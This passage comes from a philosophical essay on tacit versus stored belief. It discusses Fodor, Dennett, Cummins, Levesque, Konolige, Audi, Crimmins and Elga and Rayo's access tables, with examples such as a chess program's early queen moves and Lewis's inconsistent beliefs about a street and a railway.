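His other, more serious complaint is that if the division is real, there must be a fact about which of her beliefs Cynthia has stored. She might have stored that there is beer in the fridge and believe only tacitly that there is Lucky Lager there, or the reverse. She might also have stored both, or have stored neither and be able to derive both from some other record. People don't draw any such distinction when they talk about what she believes, and Schwitzgebel knows of no evidence from cognitive science for a sharp one. He doubts that timing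 her answers would settle the matter, because a question's wording also affects how long someone takes to answer it.

### Beliefs that depend on records

The argument from number refutes the claim that every belief is stored, but beliefs could still depend on stored records. If Cynthia completely forgot about the four bottles, she would presumably lose nearly all of her billion beliefs about them at once, as we would expect if they all depended on a few records.

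But the argument doesn't show that there are any such records either. The philosopher Gilbert Harman raises this worry in *Is There Mental Representation?* Almost everyone believes that 104 + 3 = 107, but few people have an explicit representation of that sum in their minds. We say that they believe it partly because they could give the answer immediately. If the ability to answer is enough in this case, it might be enough in every case, and then nobody would need any explicit beliefs.

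Harman is inclined to think that implicit beliefs depend on explicit ones, but he has trouble proving it. He considers the suggestion that someone implicitly believes the sum only if she would represent it explicitly when asked. This doesn't establish that she has inner representations, because her explicit representation might just be saying "107" aloud. He then considers animals and infants, who apparently have beliefs but cannot express them in words, so any explicit representations they form would have to be inner ones. But some philosophers and psychologists deny that creatures without language have beliefs in the full sense.

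Harman argues only that, on the best current account, implicit beliefs are fairly obvious consequences of explicit ones. He grants that a behaviourist could reject this account without logical error. The account is mostly common sense, and he describes the evidence for mental representation in general as "extremely weak".

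## Fodor and Dennett on beliefs worked out only when needed

Jerry Fodor thought there was much better evidence for mental records than Harman allowed. His evidence is the familiar fact that one thought often both causes the next and is a good reason for it. For example, Hamlet believes that somebody killed his father because he believes that Claudius did, and the belief about Claudius also justifies the other one. In *The Persistence of the Attitudes*, the first chapter of *Psychosemantics*, Fodor (1987) asks what sort of mechanism could make thoughts cause the thoughts they justify, and answers that a computer could.

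A computer responds to the physical form of its symbols and has no access to their meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* gives the example of someone who believes that if John ran, then Mary swam, and then learns that John ran. A machine that held these beliefs as sentences could check that the second matches the words between "if" and "then" in the first, and copy the words after "then". It would arrive at "Mary swam" without understanding anything, and the result would be true if the original sentences were. If minds reason this way, they must contain symbols whose form the mechanism can respond to.

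### From a strict claim to a looser one

Fodor's theory has two parts. The first is that a person believes a proposition if and only if her mind contains a symbol that means that proposition and plays the role of a belief. The second is that a train of thought is a series of such symbols, each causing the next. Philosophers call each occurrence of a symbol a *token* (the word "banana" contains three tokens of the letter "a") and say that a mind *tokens* a symbol when it produces a token of it.

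The "if and only if" in the first claim means that every belief requires a token and that every token in the right role amounts to a belief. Fodor states the claim in this strict form and then admits that it is wrong in both directions.

Some tokens are not part of any belief or desire. Fodor illustrates this with his old story about tying shoelaces, in which a little man in the head fetches a book called *Tying One's Shoes*, reads the instruction to take the left lace in the left hand, and rings the foreman in charge of grasping laces. The foreman's workers then look for the lace and flex individual fingers. The person knows how to tie her shoes and may be thinking about them, but the orders at the bottom of this hierarchy are symbols that her nervous system processes, and it would be strange to call them her beliefs.

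Beliefs without tokens matter more here. Fodor's own example is an obscure consequence, which he doesn't name, of number theory, the mathematics of whole numbers. He has never thought of it, but he would accept the proof if someone showed it to him, so one might say he believes it now. The example is more extreme than the 900 planets, because anyone can work out unaided that eight is less than 900, whereas Fodor would need someone to show him the proof. Many people would say he would acquire the belief only when he saw the proof.

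Fodor regards the problem as superficial and revises the claim to allow for it. An occurrent belief requires a token of a mental representation, while a merely dispositional belief requires only a disposition to produce one. He suggests that a person's dispositional beliefs might be everything that follows from her occurrent beliefs by principles of inference she explicitly accepts, and he doesn't mind if it is a little vague which beliefs these are.

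That covers both what people have memorised and what they could work out. Kaye notes that Fodor never explicitly says that having a belief is storing a representation, though he seems to have some such view in mind. He presumably needs one, because if only occurrent beliefs could serve as premises, a woman thinking about lunch would have no beliefs about the planets.

Fodor doesn't need to worry about dispositional beliefs because he thinks they have no effects. He argues that only something that is actually happening can cause anything, so a belief begins to affect what a person thinks or does when she tokens it.

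### Working out an answer

Suppose the host of a quiz show asks a contestant whether the Solar System has fewer than 900 planets. She has never considered this. On Fodor's account, something like the following happens:

1. *The question.* Her mind tokens a symbol that means "there are fewer than 900 planets". It is not yet a belief, because she is only considering whether it is true.
2. *The stored premise.* The question prompts her to retrieve something she learned at school, that there are eight planets.
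3. *The inference.* She compares the two numbers. She might do this by a rule that any one-digit number is smaller than any three-digit number, which she can apply just by looking at the form of "8" and "900".
4. *The new token.* She now has a symbol that means "there are fewer than 900 planets" in the role of a belief.
5. *The act.* Together with her wish to win and her belief that the green button means "yes", the new belief causes her to press the green button.

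The belief about 900 planets has no effect on the contestant until the fourth step, although an hour earlier she was already disposed to form it and her husband might have said truthfully that she believed it. If she remembers the question on the way home, the belief is stored and she can retrieve it without working it out again.

To get the answer, she needed a fact about the planets and a way of comparing numbers. Fodor requires a token for the fact, but allows that the method of comparison might be built into her mind without any symbol describing it.

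### Pure water and core cases

Fodor defends his looser claim by comparing it with chemistry. Chemists say that water is H₂O, but the water that people drink, sail on and bathe in contains many other things. This doesn't refute the chemists, because their formula applies to pure samples, even though these are rare in nature. Common sense was still right that there is water in the Charles River. Fodor says psychologists can likewise identify beliefs with tokens in what he calls the *core cases* and treat the other cases as derivative.

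A theorist who could choose the core cases freely would never have to admit a counterexample. Chemists avoid this problem because they have independent grounds for saying that river water is impure. Fodor accepts that he needs a principle too, and takes it from the second part of his theory. A case is core when having the thought is an episode in a mental process, such as a step in the person's reasoning or in her decision to act. If a thought has that role and no symbol expresses it, the theory is false. Fodor's slogan for this is "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", where "intentional" refers to what a state is about, not to doing something on purpose.

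According to Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, Fodor counts content as explicit only if a symbol expresses it through its own structure, as a sentence does through its words and their order. Steiner thinks this is too narrow. A network can store many pieces of information in the same set of connections, with each connection contributing to several pieces, so that no piece has a separate symbol. He argues that theorists should not define explicit representation by any one way of encoding information.

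The comparison with water fits the quiz contestant quite well. River water quenches thirst because most of it is H₂O, and the contestant can answer the question because she has stored the number of planets. In both examples, something that meets the strict definition explains why the impure case behaves as it does. The comparison fits much less well when a system seems to have a belief that doesn't follow from anything it has stored.

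### The program that got its queen out early

Dennett gave an example of this kind in the same review as the zebras. The designer of a chess program had told him what was wrong with a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could then usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But Dennett says nothing in the rival program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

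The contestant could work out that there are fewer than 900 planets if someone asked her. The chess program had no premises from which it could derive the principle about its queen, and no use for the conclusion, yet it acted on that principle in game after game. Fodor recognises that his point about dispositions does not help here, because the program already operates on the principle and is not merely disposed to adopt it.

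Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, shows how this could come about. He first sets aside a less interesting possibility. A program might contain a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, and so create the goal of moving the queen while it was running, even though its code never mentioned the queen. That goal would be an ordinary explicit representation. In the case that interests him, no such goal exists at any point:

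1. The programmer wants to keep the queen back, so the program looks first at moves by its least valuable pieces and turns to the queen only if none of those moves is good enough.
2. To decide whether a move is good enough, the program scores it, and the scoring gives a lot of weight to aggression. This suits the middle and end of a game.
3. Early in the game, hardly any move by a minor piece is aggressive, so these moves get low scores.
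4. The program rejects them, turns to the queen, and moves it.

A measure meant to keep the queen on its starting square therefore brings it out, and neither the programmer nor the program ever had the goal of moving the queen early. The order of a program's steps can also carry information that the program never records. Cummins describes a program for finding faults in circuits that tests the capacitors only after checking the power supply. Once it reaches the capacitors, it needs no record that the power supply works, because it could not have reached them otherwise.

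In another version, the cause lies partly outside the program. Its tactics for controlling the centre of the board are poor, and good opponents respond in ways that mean it can protect its knights only by moving its queen. Cummins compares this to directions to his house that rely on counting turnings and looking for a neighbour's car. Someone who follows them will usually arrive, but nobody could work out the address from the directions alone.

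### Following a rule without believing it

Cummins concludes that a system can contain information without believing it. He applies this even to a chess program whose code explicitly tells it to move its queen early. The program merely carries out that instruction, much as a rubber band "carries out" the rule that it should stretch when pulled. He says a system believes something only if the system represents it, can use it as a premise in reasoning, and can reassess it in light of evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand could meet these conditions, but its instruction about the queen does not.

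One might object that the computer does store the code, on a disk. Cummins answers that the chess program doesn't read that code. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, reads it and runs the chess program. If engineers built the same program into a circuit, it would play the same moves without any stored code.

His example of fixing appliances makes the difference clearer. A novice whose toaster doesn't start remembers that appliances don't work when they are unplugged, and reasons that she should check the plug. An expert just checks the plug. The novice could use her belief in many other ways, such as to stop a noisy fan or to explain to a child why the lamp is dark. The expert's routine applies only when an appliance won't start. He presumably has the novice's belief too, but he doesn't need to consult it.

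Fodor's reply to Dennett is similar. The thought "I'd better get the queen out" never occurs during the program's computations, so his slogan doesn't require a symbol for it. He does require symbols for the positions of the pieces, because the program computes with those. In general, a mind may have its rules built in, but it must explicitly represent whatever it applies them to. Fodor is willing to treat the designer's remark as a derivative case of believing, whereas Cummins denies that the program believes it at all.

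Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, suggests that the program has a tacit *desire* to get its queen out, because its design has the function of bringing this about. That might be right for a program whose designer favoured early queen moves. It doesn't fit the first version of Cummins's story, in which the designer was trying to prevent these moves and they are a malfunction.

### Dennett's four kinds of representation

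In *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), Dennett distinguished several ways a system can represent something. The distinctions are given here as Chandler reports them, but the chessboard and planet examples below are not from Chandler's account.

| Kind | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | The system has a structured symbol in the place where it would use it, and a way of reading it. | A chess program's record of where the pieces stand. |
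| **Implicit** | The information follows logically from something explicit. | An unknown theorem, for someone who has memorised the axioms it follows from. |
| **Potentially explicit** | The system could derive the information from what it has explicitly. | That there are fewer than 900 planets, for someone who knows that there are eight. |
| **Tacit** | No symbol expresses or implies the information, but it helps to explain what the system does. | The rules of arithmetic, for a pocket calculator. |

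Dennett reserves "tacit" for cases like the calculator, which contains no statement of the rules of addition but has circuits that produce the right sums. He would instead call the contestant's unstored belief about the 900 planets implicit, and also potentially explicit.

Something can be implicit in what a system has stored, in Dennett's sense, without being potentially explicit, because the system may be unable to derive it. A schoolchild who memorises the axioms of arithmetic implicitly represents every theorem that follows from them, but can derive only a few. To predict what the child will say, we need to know which theorems the child can derive.

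Dennett argued that merely implicit information can still be useful for prediction. He imagined four people who have different information about a murder in Trafalgar Square, where each person's information implies the same further proposition. An observer can predict that all four will say "yes" when asked whether that proposition is true, even if no two have stored the same record. Chandler replies that they can say "yes" only because each can derive the answer, so the example is about potentially explicit information. This seems right, since an observer who learned that one of the four was too confused to draw the conclusion would change the prediction.

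Fodor accepts the first three kinds. He also accepts that a machine can have rules of the fourth kind, since its program may be built into its circuits. So he and Dennett largely agree about what the chess program contains. They disagree about whether something can be a belief in the full sense if nothing in the system represents it, and whether mentioning it can explain what the system does.

### Why some rules must be built in

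The problem that Dennett took from Lewis Carroll shows that every reasoner needs some rules it does not merely store. Suppose a machine has stored two sentences, "If John ran, then Mary swam" and "John ran". To infer "Mary swam", it needs *modus ponens*, the rule that from "if P then Q" and "P", one may infer "Q".

Suppose the machine's builders store this rule as a third sentence: "If 'if P then Q' and 'P' are both true, then 'Q' is true." The third sentence is itself an "if" sentence, so the machine needs modus ponens to apply it to the first two. A fourth sentence would help no more than Achilles's extra premises did. The machine will never infer anything unless it has some mechanism that simply writes "Mary swam" when it finds the two original sentences.

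Fodor compares a computer that contains only stored principles to a blackboard with the principles written on it. He says it has Hamlet's problem: "When you turn the thing on, nothing happens." This is why his slogan applies to the thoughts a person reasons with but not to all the rules she follows in reasoning.

The argument shows that at least one rule must be built in, but not which one. A machine could have a mechanism for modus ponens and store all its other rules as sentences, or it could have mechanisms for hundreds of rules. Observers may not be able to tell from a machine's answers which rules are built in. Fodor, citing an earlier paper by Cummins, notes that for any machine that follows stored instructions, there could be another that gives the same answers with its instructions built into the hardware.

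The argument also doesn't show that anyone has tacit beliefs about the world. People can use a built-in rule to get from some beliefs to others without having any opinion about the rule. Most people reason by modus ponens every day and have never heard of it. A logician who has read in a textbook that modus ponens is valid has a stored belief about it, but she could already reason with it before she read that.

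Critics had claimed that Fodor's approach would absurdly imply that the planets represent Kepler's laws, because they move as those laws describe. Fodor replies that we have reason to say a system represents a rule only if a state with that content helps cause the system's behavior, not whenever the behavior fits the rule. No such state helps cause a planet's motion.

### Floors, taps and doorknobs

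Fodor's slogan risks being true by definition. He says that thoughts need tokens when they are episodes in mental processes, and that mental processes are series of tokens. Together, these claims mean only that thoughts need tokens when they are part of a series of tokens. To test the theory, we need another way to tell when a belief has caused an action. The obvious way is to ask whether we would ordinarily explain the action by citing the belief.

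Suppose Maria walks across the kitchen in a friend's new flat to fill the kettle, without thinking about the floor. If someone asked why she didn't test it with her foot first, it would be natural to answer that she believed it would hold her. Kaye gives similar examples involving taps and doorknobs. Our beliefs about what they do seem to explain why we turn them, yet hardly anyone can remember affirming those beliefs.

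Kaye uses these cases against the view that the core beliefs are those a person has consciously affirmed. Fodor need not accept that view, because he thinks that much of what is in the mind is unconscious. He could therefore say that Maria unconsciously tokened a belief that the floor would hold her. That is possible, but in the same few steps she also assumed, among other things, that the floor was not electrified, was not covered in wet paint, and would not swing open like a trapdoor. We could explain her failure to check for any of these in the same way, but then her mind would have to token a great mass of beliefs just to cross a kitchen, and the argument from number would apply again.

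The alternative is that Maria tokened no belief about the strength of the floor. Perhaps she has a routine that keeps her walking over any level surface until she notices a sign of danger. If her friend had told her the boards were rotten, she would have formed a new explicit belief, which would have interrupted the routine. This seems a more plausible account of how people walk. But it implies that the belief that the floor would hold her did not help cause her to walk, although citing that belief sounded like an ordinary explanation of what she did.

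Chandler thinks such a belief can explain an action without being one of its causes. On his proposal, an organism tacitly believes that a condition holds if its behaviour can do its job only when the condition holds, and no part of the organism has the function of checking for it. Maria can see whether there are holes in the floor, but she cannot detect hidden rot as she walks, so she would tacitly believe that the boards were sound. The belief would help explain why walking works as a way of crossing rooms, but not what made her start walking at that moment.

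This avoids attributing beliefs to the planets, because their movements have no function, but it is still very permissive. Some fungi catch roundworms by strangling them in a small loop, and Chandler is willing to say that the fungus does this because it *wants* to kill and eat the worm. Anyone who thinks a fungus has no wants will also need a stricter account of tacit belief.

Fodor's theory can probably do without the belief about the floor. Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, explains why it matters to him that beliefs and desires are causes. Part of the reason is an argument of Donald Davidson's. People often have several reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. Maria might have wanted both tea and to overhear a conversation in the kitchen. Either desire would have given her a reason to go in, and it seems that only a fact about causes could settle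 which one she acted on. But she would have relied on the floor in either case, so we can know why she went without knowing whether a belief about the floor caused her to walk.

Taps are harder for Fodor. If Maria turns the tap because she believes that this will produce water, the belief is part of her reason for turning it. She might instead have turned it to see whether the handle was loose. Fodor could say that she tokened the belief unconsciously, or that she has filled so many kettles that wanting water is enough to make her turn the tap, like the expert who goes straight to the plug. She could also use the belief in other ways, for instance by running the tap to drown out her own conversation, but this shows only that she can token the belief when she needs it, not that she did so when she filled the kettle.

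Fodor's theory is more convincing when people do something new. If the tap had no handle and Maria had to work out that a pedal under the sink turned it on, she would presumably have had the thought "pressing this will produce water" before she pressed it. But if habits and built-in routines guide most of what people do, such cases may be rare. Fodor could reply that pure water is rare too, but chemists can collect a pure sample and test it, while nobody can yet check whether Maria tokened a belief about the tap.

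The retreat to core cases therefore leaves Fodor with a substantial, falsifiable theory of reasoning but no definition of belief. He concedes that people believe things they have never tokened, so believing something cannot consist in having a symbol in the right role. He might not have minded. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later suggested that the standards for what counts as a belief are "so vague and pragmatic" that psychologists may have no use for the category. He needed psychology to include some states that have content and cause behaviour.

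This is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what people believe. Fodor's only suggestion about unstored beliefs is that they are whatever follows from a person's other beliefs by principles she accepts. By that standard, a mathematician who accepted the usual axioms in 1950 already believed Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody proved until the 1990s.

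## Which unstored propositions does someone already believe?

The simplest rule is that a person believes everything that follows logically from her stored beliefs, known as their *deductive closure*. Fodor's suggestion is close to this. The rule is exact and needs no arbitrary cut-off, but it falsely implies that people are *logically omniscient*, meaning that they believe every truth of logic and everything that follows from their beliefs.

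Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, use an example to show how badly standard decision theory fits ordinary thinking. Professor Moriarty gives John Watson a logic problem that takes experts hours, and will set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Obviously he should look at it. But the theory represents a person's degrees of belief as probabilities and gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so Watson would already be certain of the answer and reading the note would be a waste of effort.

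Someone might defend closure as a description of an ideal reasoner. That may be right, but it doesn't help to say what Watson believes.

Closure has an even stranger result for people whose beliefs conflict. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), the philosopher David Lewis described a mistake he had made about Princeton. He had thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. If the street runs east–west and the railway north–south, they are not parallel. Closure therefore implies that Lewis believed both that they were parallel and that they were not, and from there he could have proved anything:

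1. The street and the railway are parallel.
2. So either the street and the railway are parallel or the Earth is flat.
3. The street and the railway are not parallel.
4. So the Earth is flat.

Line 2 follows from line 1 because an "either/or" sentence is true if one of its halves is. Line 4 follows because line 3 rules out the other half. Any sentence could take the place of "the Earth is flat". Since nearly everyone has some conflicting beliefs, nearly everyone would believe everything.

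### Levesque's logic of explicit belief

This problem mattered in practice to AI researchers because a program with a database of facts can't work out everything that follows from them. A theory on which the program "knows" all the consequences is therefore a poor guide to what it will do. Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) offered an alternative to the usual theory, which the logician Jaakko Hintikka had begun.

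In Hintikka's theory, a person believes whatever is true in every possible world compatible with her beliefs. A possible world is a complete way things could be, so every sentence is either true or false in it and never both. If her beliefs contradict each other, no world is compatible with them. The theory then implies that she believes every sentence, because there is no compatible world in which any sentence is false.

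Levesque kept roughly this definition for *implicit* belief. For *explicit* belief, he replaced worlds with *situations*, which can support the truth of a sentence, its falsity, both, or neither. Someone explicitly believes a sentence if every situation compatible with her beliefs supports its truth.

Suppose that Lewis explicitly believed lines 1 and 3 of the argument. Every situation compatible with his beliefs then supports both the truth and the falsity of "the street and the railway are parallel", but some of these situations may support nothing about the shape of the Earth. Such situations still support line 2, because they support its first half, but they don't support line 4. The last step of the argument therefore fails, and Lewis could explicitly believe a contradiction without explicitly believing that the Earth is flat. He would still implicitly believe everything, since no possible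 world is compatible with a contradiction.

This solves the problem of contradictions for explicit belief, but "explicit" here doesn't mean "stored". In Levesque's logic, as line 2 shows, anyone who explicitly believes that the street and the railway are parallel also explicitly believes that either they are parallel or the Earth is flat. The same holds for every other sentence that could follow the "or", and nobody stores all of the resulting beliefs.

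The logic also leaves out beliefs that people rely on. Suppose Cynthia explicitly believes that the lagers are in the fridge door, and that if they are in the door, they are in the fridge. It doesn't follow that she explicitly believes they are in the fridge, because a situation might support both the truth and the falsity of "the lagers are in the door". The falsity is enough to make the "if" sentence true, whatever the situation supports about the fridge. So on Levesque's account, Cynthia explicitly believes endless "either/or" sentences that would never cross her mind, but may not explicitly believe that the lagers are in the fridge, even though that belief is why she goes there for a drink.

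### Konolige's model and a worked example

A more direct approach is to describe what the believer can derive. In *A Deductive Model of Belief*, Konolige (1983) proposed a model in which an agent has a base of stored sentences and a set of inference rules, and believes whatever it can derive from the base by those rules. The rules may be incomplete, in which case the agent cannot derive everything that follows logically from the base. The model makes precise Field and Lycan's distinction between stored and tacit beliefs.

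Suppose Cynthia has stored three sentences: there are four lagers in the fridge door, lager is beer, and whatever is in the door is in the fridge. Give her two rules:

- *Kind.* If there are four of one thing in a place, and that thing is a kind of something else, infer that there are four of the something else in that place.
- *Place.* If there are four of something in one place, and whatever is in that place is also in another, infer that there are four of it in the other place.

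"Four" has to mean "at least four", because there may be more beer on the shelves.

| Steps | What Cynthia's beliefs gain |
|---|---|
| **Zero** | There are four lagers in the fridge door. Lager is beer. Whatever is in the door is in the fridge. |
| **One** | There are four beers in the fridge door (by *kind*). There are four lagers in the fridge (by *place*). |
| **Two** | There are four beers in the fridge (by *place* from the beers in the door, or by *kind* from the lagers in the fridge). |

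The rules produce nothing new after two steps, leaving Cynthia with six beliefs, three of them tacit. She doesn't believe that there are fewer than 100 bottles, because she has no rule for comparing numbers and no record that rules out a crate on the bottom shelf. She also doesn't believe that either there are four lagers in the door or the Earth is flat, because neither rule produces "either/or" sentences. If she stored a contradiction by mistake, the rules would produce only a limited number of beliefs from it.

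The model makes it harder to say what someone does *not* believe. One extra sentence in Cynthia's base might let her derive something we thought was beyond her, so we would have to know that we had listed every relevant sentence. Konolige's thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, includes a theory of this kind of ignorance, which works by limiting the information available to the agent.

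Konolige's agent can apply its rules any number of times, so it may be able to derive a great deal from very few rules. Modus ponens and a handful of axioms are enough to prove every truth of the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not". Watson can certainly use modus ponens, so if we want a model in which he doesn't believe the answer to Moriarty's problem, we have to limit how many steps he may take as well as which rules he has.

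Kaplan and Schubert (2000) instead limit a person's beliefs to what she has explicitly learned and what some finite computation can reach from it. Their logic leaves open what that computation is. If two people's mechanisms work alike, one can find out what the other believes by running his own. This plausibly explains how Cynthia's husband knows that she thinks there is beer in the house. He considers what she has seen and draws the conclusion himself. But the account doesn't specify which computations a person must already have available to count as believing the result, and Watson's hours of work on the logic problem would also be a finite computation.

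It's tempting to avoid counting by saying that people believe whatever *obviously* follows from their beliefs. This fails because a tacit belief is itself a belief, so more things obviously follow from it, and a long proof is just a chain of obvious steps. Elga and Rayo show that the same thing happens with degrees of confidence. Write q(A) for a person's confidence in A. If A₁ obviously entails A₂, a sensible person is at least as confident of A₂ as of A₁. In a proof that runs from A₁ to Aₙ by obvious steps, we then have

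q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

and so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). She must be at least as confident of the last line of the proof as of the first, even if the proof has a thousand lines and she has never seen it. Any limit therefore has to count steps from what she has stored, not from whatever she already believes.

### Why 112 is a problem for counting steps

Many people learned at school that a number is divisible by 3 if and only if the sum of its digits is. Someone who has stored this rule can use it on 112:

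1. 1 + 1 = 2.
2. 2 + 2 = 4.
3. 4 is not divisible by 3.
4. So 112 is not divisible by 3.

In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel offers a counterexample to the proposal that people believe whatever they can swiftly derive. Unless you spend a lot of time thinking about which numbers are divisible by which, he says, you were only disposed to believe that 112 is not divisible by 3, and didn't believe it until you worked it out.

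Suppose Cynthia has also stored that whatever is in the fridge is in the kitchen, and that whatever is in the kitchen is in the house. Deriving that there is beer in the house also takes her four steps, one use of *kind* and three of *place*. If the limit is four steps, people believe that 112 is not divisible by 3 before they have thought about it, but if the limit is three, Cynthia doesn't believe that there is beer in her house.

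If we changed the count of steps without independent evidence about how Cynthia reasons, we would be choosing the steps to fit the answer we wanted. For example, we could suppose that she has a direct record that whatever is in the fridge is in the house, or we could count carrying a running total as an extra step.

The number of steps also depends on the format of her records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares storing information in sentences with storing it in a map. If you move a mountain north on a map, you also change its distance from the coast and the direction of the walk from the mountain to the oasis. If you change the sentence "the mountain peak is 15 km north of the river" to say 20 km, every other sentence stays the same until you work out the consequences. If Cynthia has a mental map of her home with the bottles marked on it, the map already shows that they are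 in the door, the fridge, the kitchen and the house, so she needs no steps to add those places. Her husband might have the same information in sentences and need three steps, yet they would both drive past the off-licence for the same reason.

Some philosophers would resist the verdict on 112. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, recalls explaining the digit rule to his ten-year-old daughter. A two-digit number with digits *a* and *b* is 10*a* + *b*, which equals 9*a* + (*a* + *b*). Since 9*a* is divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as *a* + *b* when divided by 3. (In the same way, 112 is 108 + 4, and 108 is divisible by 3.) Schwarz says his daughter already knew everything he told her, and that he only helped her make it explicit.

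Schwarz is probably right that no single step was news to the girl. But someone can know every step of an argument without believing its conclusion. Before the explanation, she could not have used the rule to check her homework. Schwarz describes such failures as problems of access, and access seems to be what matters for belief in these examples. If a teacher announced that 112 children had split into teams of three with nobody left over, most people who know the digit rule would notice nothing wrong. But if someone told Cynthia that her guests had left early because there was no beer in the house, she would object immediately.

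### Retrieving a belief and forming one

Robert Audi's "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994) says that a person with a dispositional belief can retrieve it from memory, while a person with only a disposition to believe something has to form the belief first. Audi compares beliefs currently in mind to text on a computer screen, dispositional beliefs to text in memory that the user can scroll to, and dispositions to believe to results that the machine could compute but hasn't.

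One of his examples is a man talking too loudly during an excited dinner conversation. The man would realise this as soon as he thought about it, but he doesn't believe it yet. That seems clearly right, because if he believed it, he would presumably lower his voice.

The loud talker is a counterexample to the simplest definition of tacit belief, on which someone tacitly believes whatever they would agree to if asked. He would agree that he was talking loudly, but only because the question would make him notice it. The definition also fails for stored beliefs, since Kate believed that Elizabeth died in 1603 but, in her panic, would not confidently have said so. Lycan also objected to simple definitions of tacit belief.

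Audi's criterion also gives a plausible answer about 112, because most people have no record of that fact to retrieve. But most people also have no record that 98.124 is larger than 98, which is another of his examples, and Cynthia may have no record that there is beer in the house. If we apply the criterion strictly, all of these are only dispositions to believe, there are no tacit beliefs, and Cynthia's husband is again wrong about what she thinks.

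People partly reconstruct what they remember, so it is also not always clear whether someone has retrieved a belief or formed one. A woman trying to remember where she parked might combine a vague image of a red door with her knowledge that only one street nearby has such a door. She has inferred where the car is, but most of us would say that she remembered.

Mark Crimmins's "Tacitness and Virtual Beliefs" (1992) makes the more permissive proposal that someone tacitly believes a proposition if it is *as if* she had a stored belief in it. If Cynthia had a stored belief that there is beer in the house, she would drive past the off-licence, offer a guest a beer, and be surprised to find none. She is ready to do all of this anyway, so on Crimmins's proposal she tacitly believes that there is beer in the house.

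We also get the expected verdicts in the other examples. Someone who had stored that 112 is not divisible by 3 would question the teacher's announcement, but most people wouldn't. If the man at dinner had stored that he was talking too loudly, he would talk more quietly. We can reach these verdicts without knowing how many steps of inference anyone would need, or whether they think in sentences or maps.

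The proposal must allow for small differences. If Cynthia had a separate record that there is beer in the house, she might answer a question about it a fraction of a second faster, and we presumably want to ignore that. A representationalist can still accept the proposal, because it explains tacit beliefs by comparing them with stored ones. Schwitzgebel counts Crimmins among several representationalists, including Pat Manfredi (1993), who noticed the problem of tacit belief, but he thinks their literature petered out without leading anywhere useful.

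### The street and the railway

Lewis's mistake is a harder test. He had stored the propositions that Nassau Street ran east–west and that the railway was parallel to it. Did he also believe that the railway ran east–west?

It follows in a single step, so a step-counter has to say that Lewis believed it. But he had also stored that the railway ran north–south. From this and the direction of the street, he could derive in one more step that the two crossed at right angles, so the step-counter must say that he believed this too, along with its opposite. A theorist who follows Konolige can leave out the rules that would lead from this contradiction to the belief that the Earth is flat. But it would still be misleading to say that Lewis believed the street and the railway crossed. When he eventually put his beliefs together, he drew neither conclusion and decided that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

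On Audi's criterion, Lewis had three stored beliefs and had not yet formed any others from them. That seems right, but we can't tell from it which of the three would guide him on a particular day. Lewis proposed that his beliefs were in separate *fragments*, which guided him in different situations. No fragment contained all three, so he never believed the obviously inconsistent claim that the street ran east–west *and* the railway ran north–south *and* the two were parallel.

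Levesque's logic can't describe him in this way. If every situation compatible with Lewis's beliefs supports each of the three sentences, then every such situation also supports the sentence that joins them with "and". The map theory has trouble with him too, because no single map could show a street and a railway as both parallel and at right angles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who thinks in maps would need several maps, and some way of relating them, to hold inconsistent beliefs. Sentences make this kind of mistake easier to explain, since a person can change or add one without checking the others.

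Crimmins's test doesn't give a single answer in Lewis's case, because whether it was as if he had a stored belief that the railway ran east–west depended on what he was doing. He might have acted as if it ran east–west while walking along Nassau Street and wondering which way the trains ran, but as if it ran north–south while picturing the train journey.

### Information for one task and not another

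Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, propose that any description of what a person knows or believes should include that dependence. They compare two phone books for the same neighbourhood, one ordered by name and the other by number. The books contain exactly the same information, but a hacker in the early 1980s who had a number and wanted a name would have needed the second. With the first, he would have had to read hundreds of pages.

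People often have access to information in memory for one purpose but not for another. Jack's neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't remember.

Elga and Rayo record such facts in an *access table*, which pairs each kind of task with the information a person can immediately use for it. A table for Lewis might have looked like this:

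| What Lewis is doing | What he can use |
|---|---|
| **Finding his way on foot from Nassau Street** | The street runs east–west, and the railway is parallel to it. |
| **Picturing a train journey** | The railway runs north–south. |

Each row is consistent, so he could act sensibly on either. The table doesn't imply that he believed the Earth was flat, because he never used the two rows together.

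Elga and Rayo use another example to show why it isn't enough to say that Lewis had contradictory beliefs. A witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness picks out beardless men, but describes a bearded one to the artist. We could say that both witnesses believe the criminal had a beard and also believe he did not. A detective who knew only this would not know what to expect from either of them, because he would also need to know which belief each witness uses for which task.

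Elga and Rayo's account also explains why many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", although they have known for years how to spell "dreamt". On hearing the answer, they might well feel that they already knew it. Elga and Rayo think that they did, and that hearing the answer only made the information available for a new purpose. Crimmins had used a similar example, the sentence "Do geese see God?", which reads the same backwards.

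In the "dreamt" puzzle, the person presumably has the spelling stored but still can't use it. Cynthia can use the fact that there is beer in the house whether or not she has stored it. Elga and Rayo therefore don't require a stored record for access. They borrow a comparison from the logician Rohit Parikh, who noted that some people who order books care only how quickly the books arrive, not whether the seller had them in a warehouse or printed them on demand. An access table likewise lists what a person can use at short notice, without specifying how her mind supplies it.

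### Thinking one thing at a time

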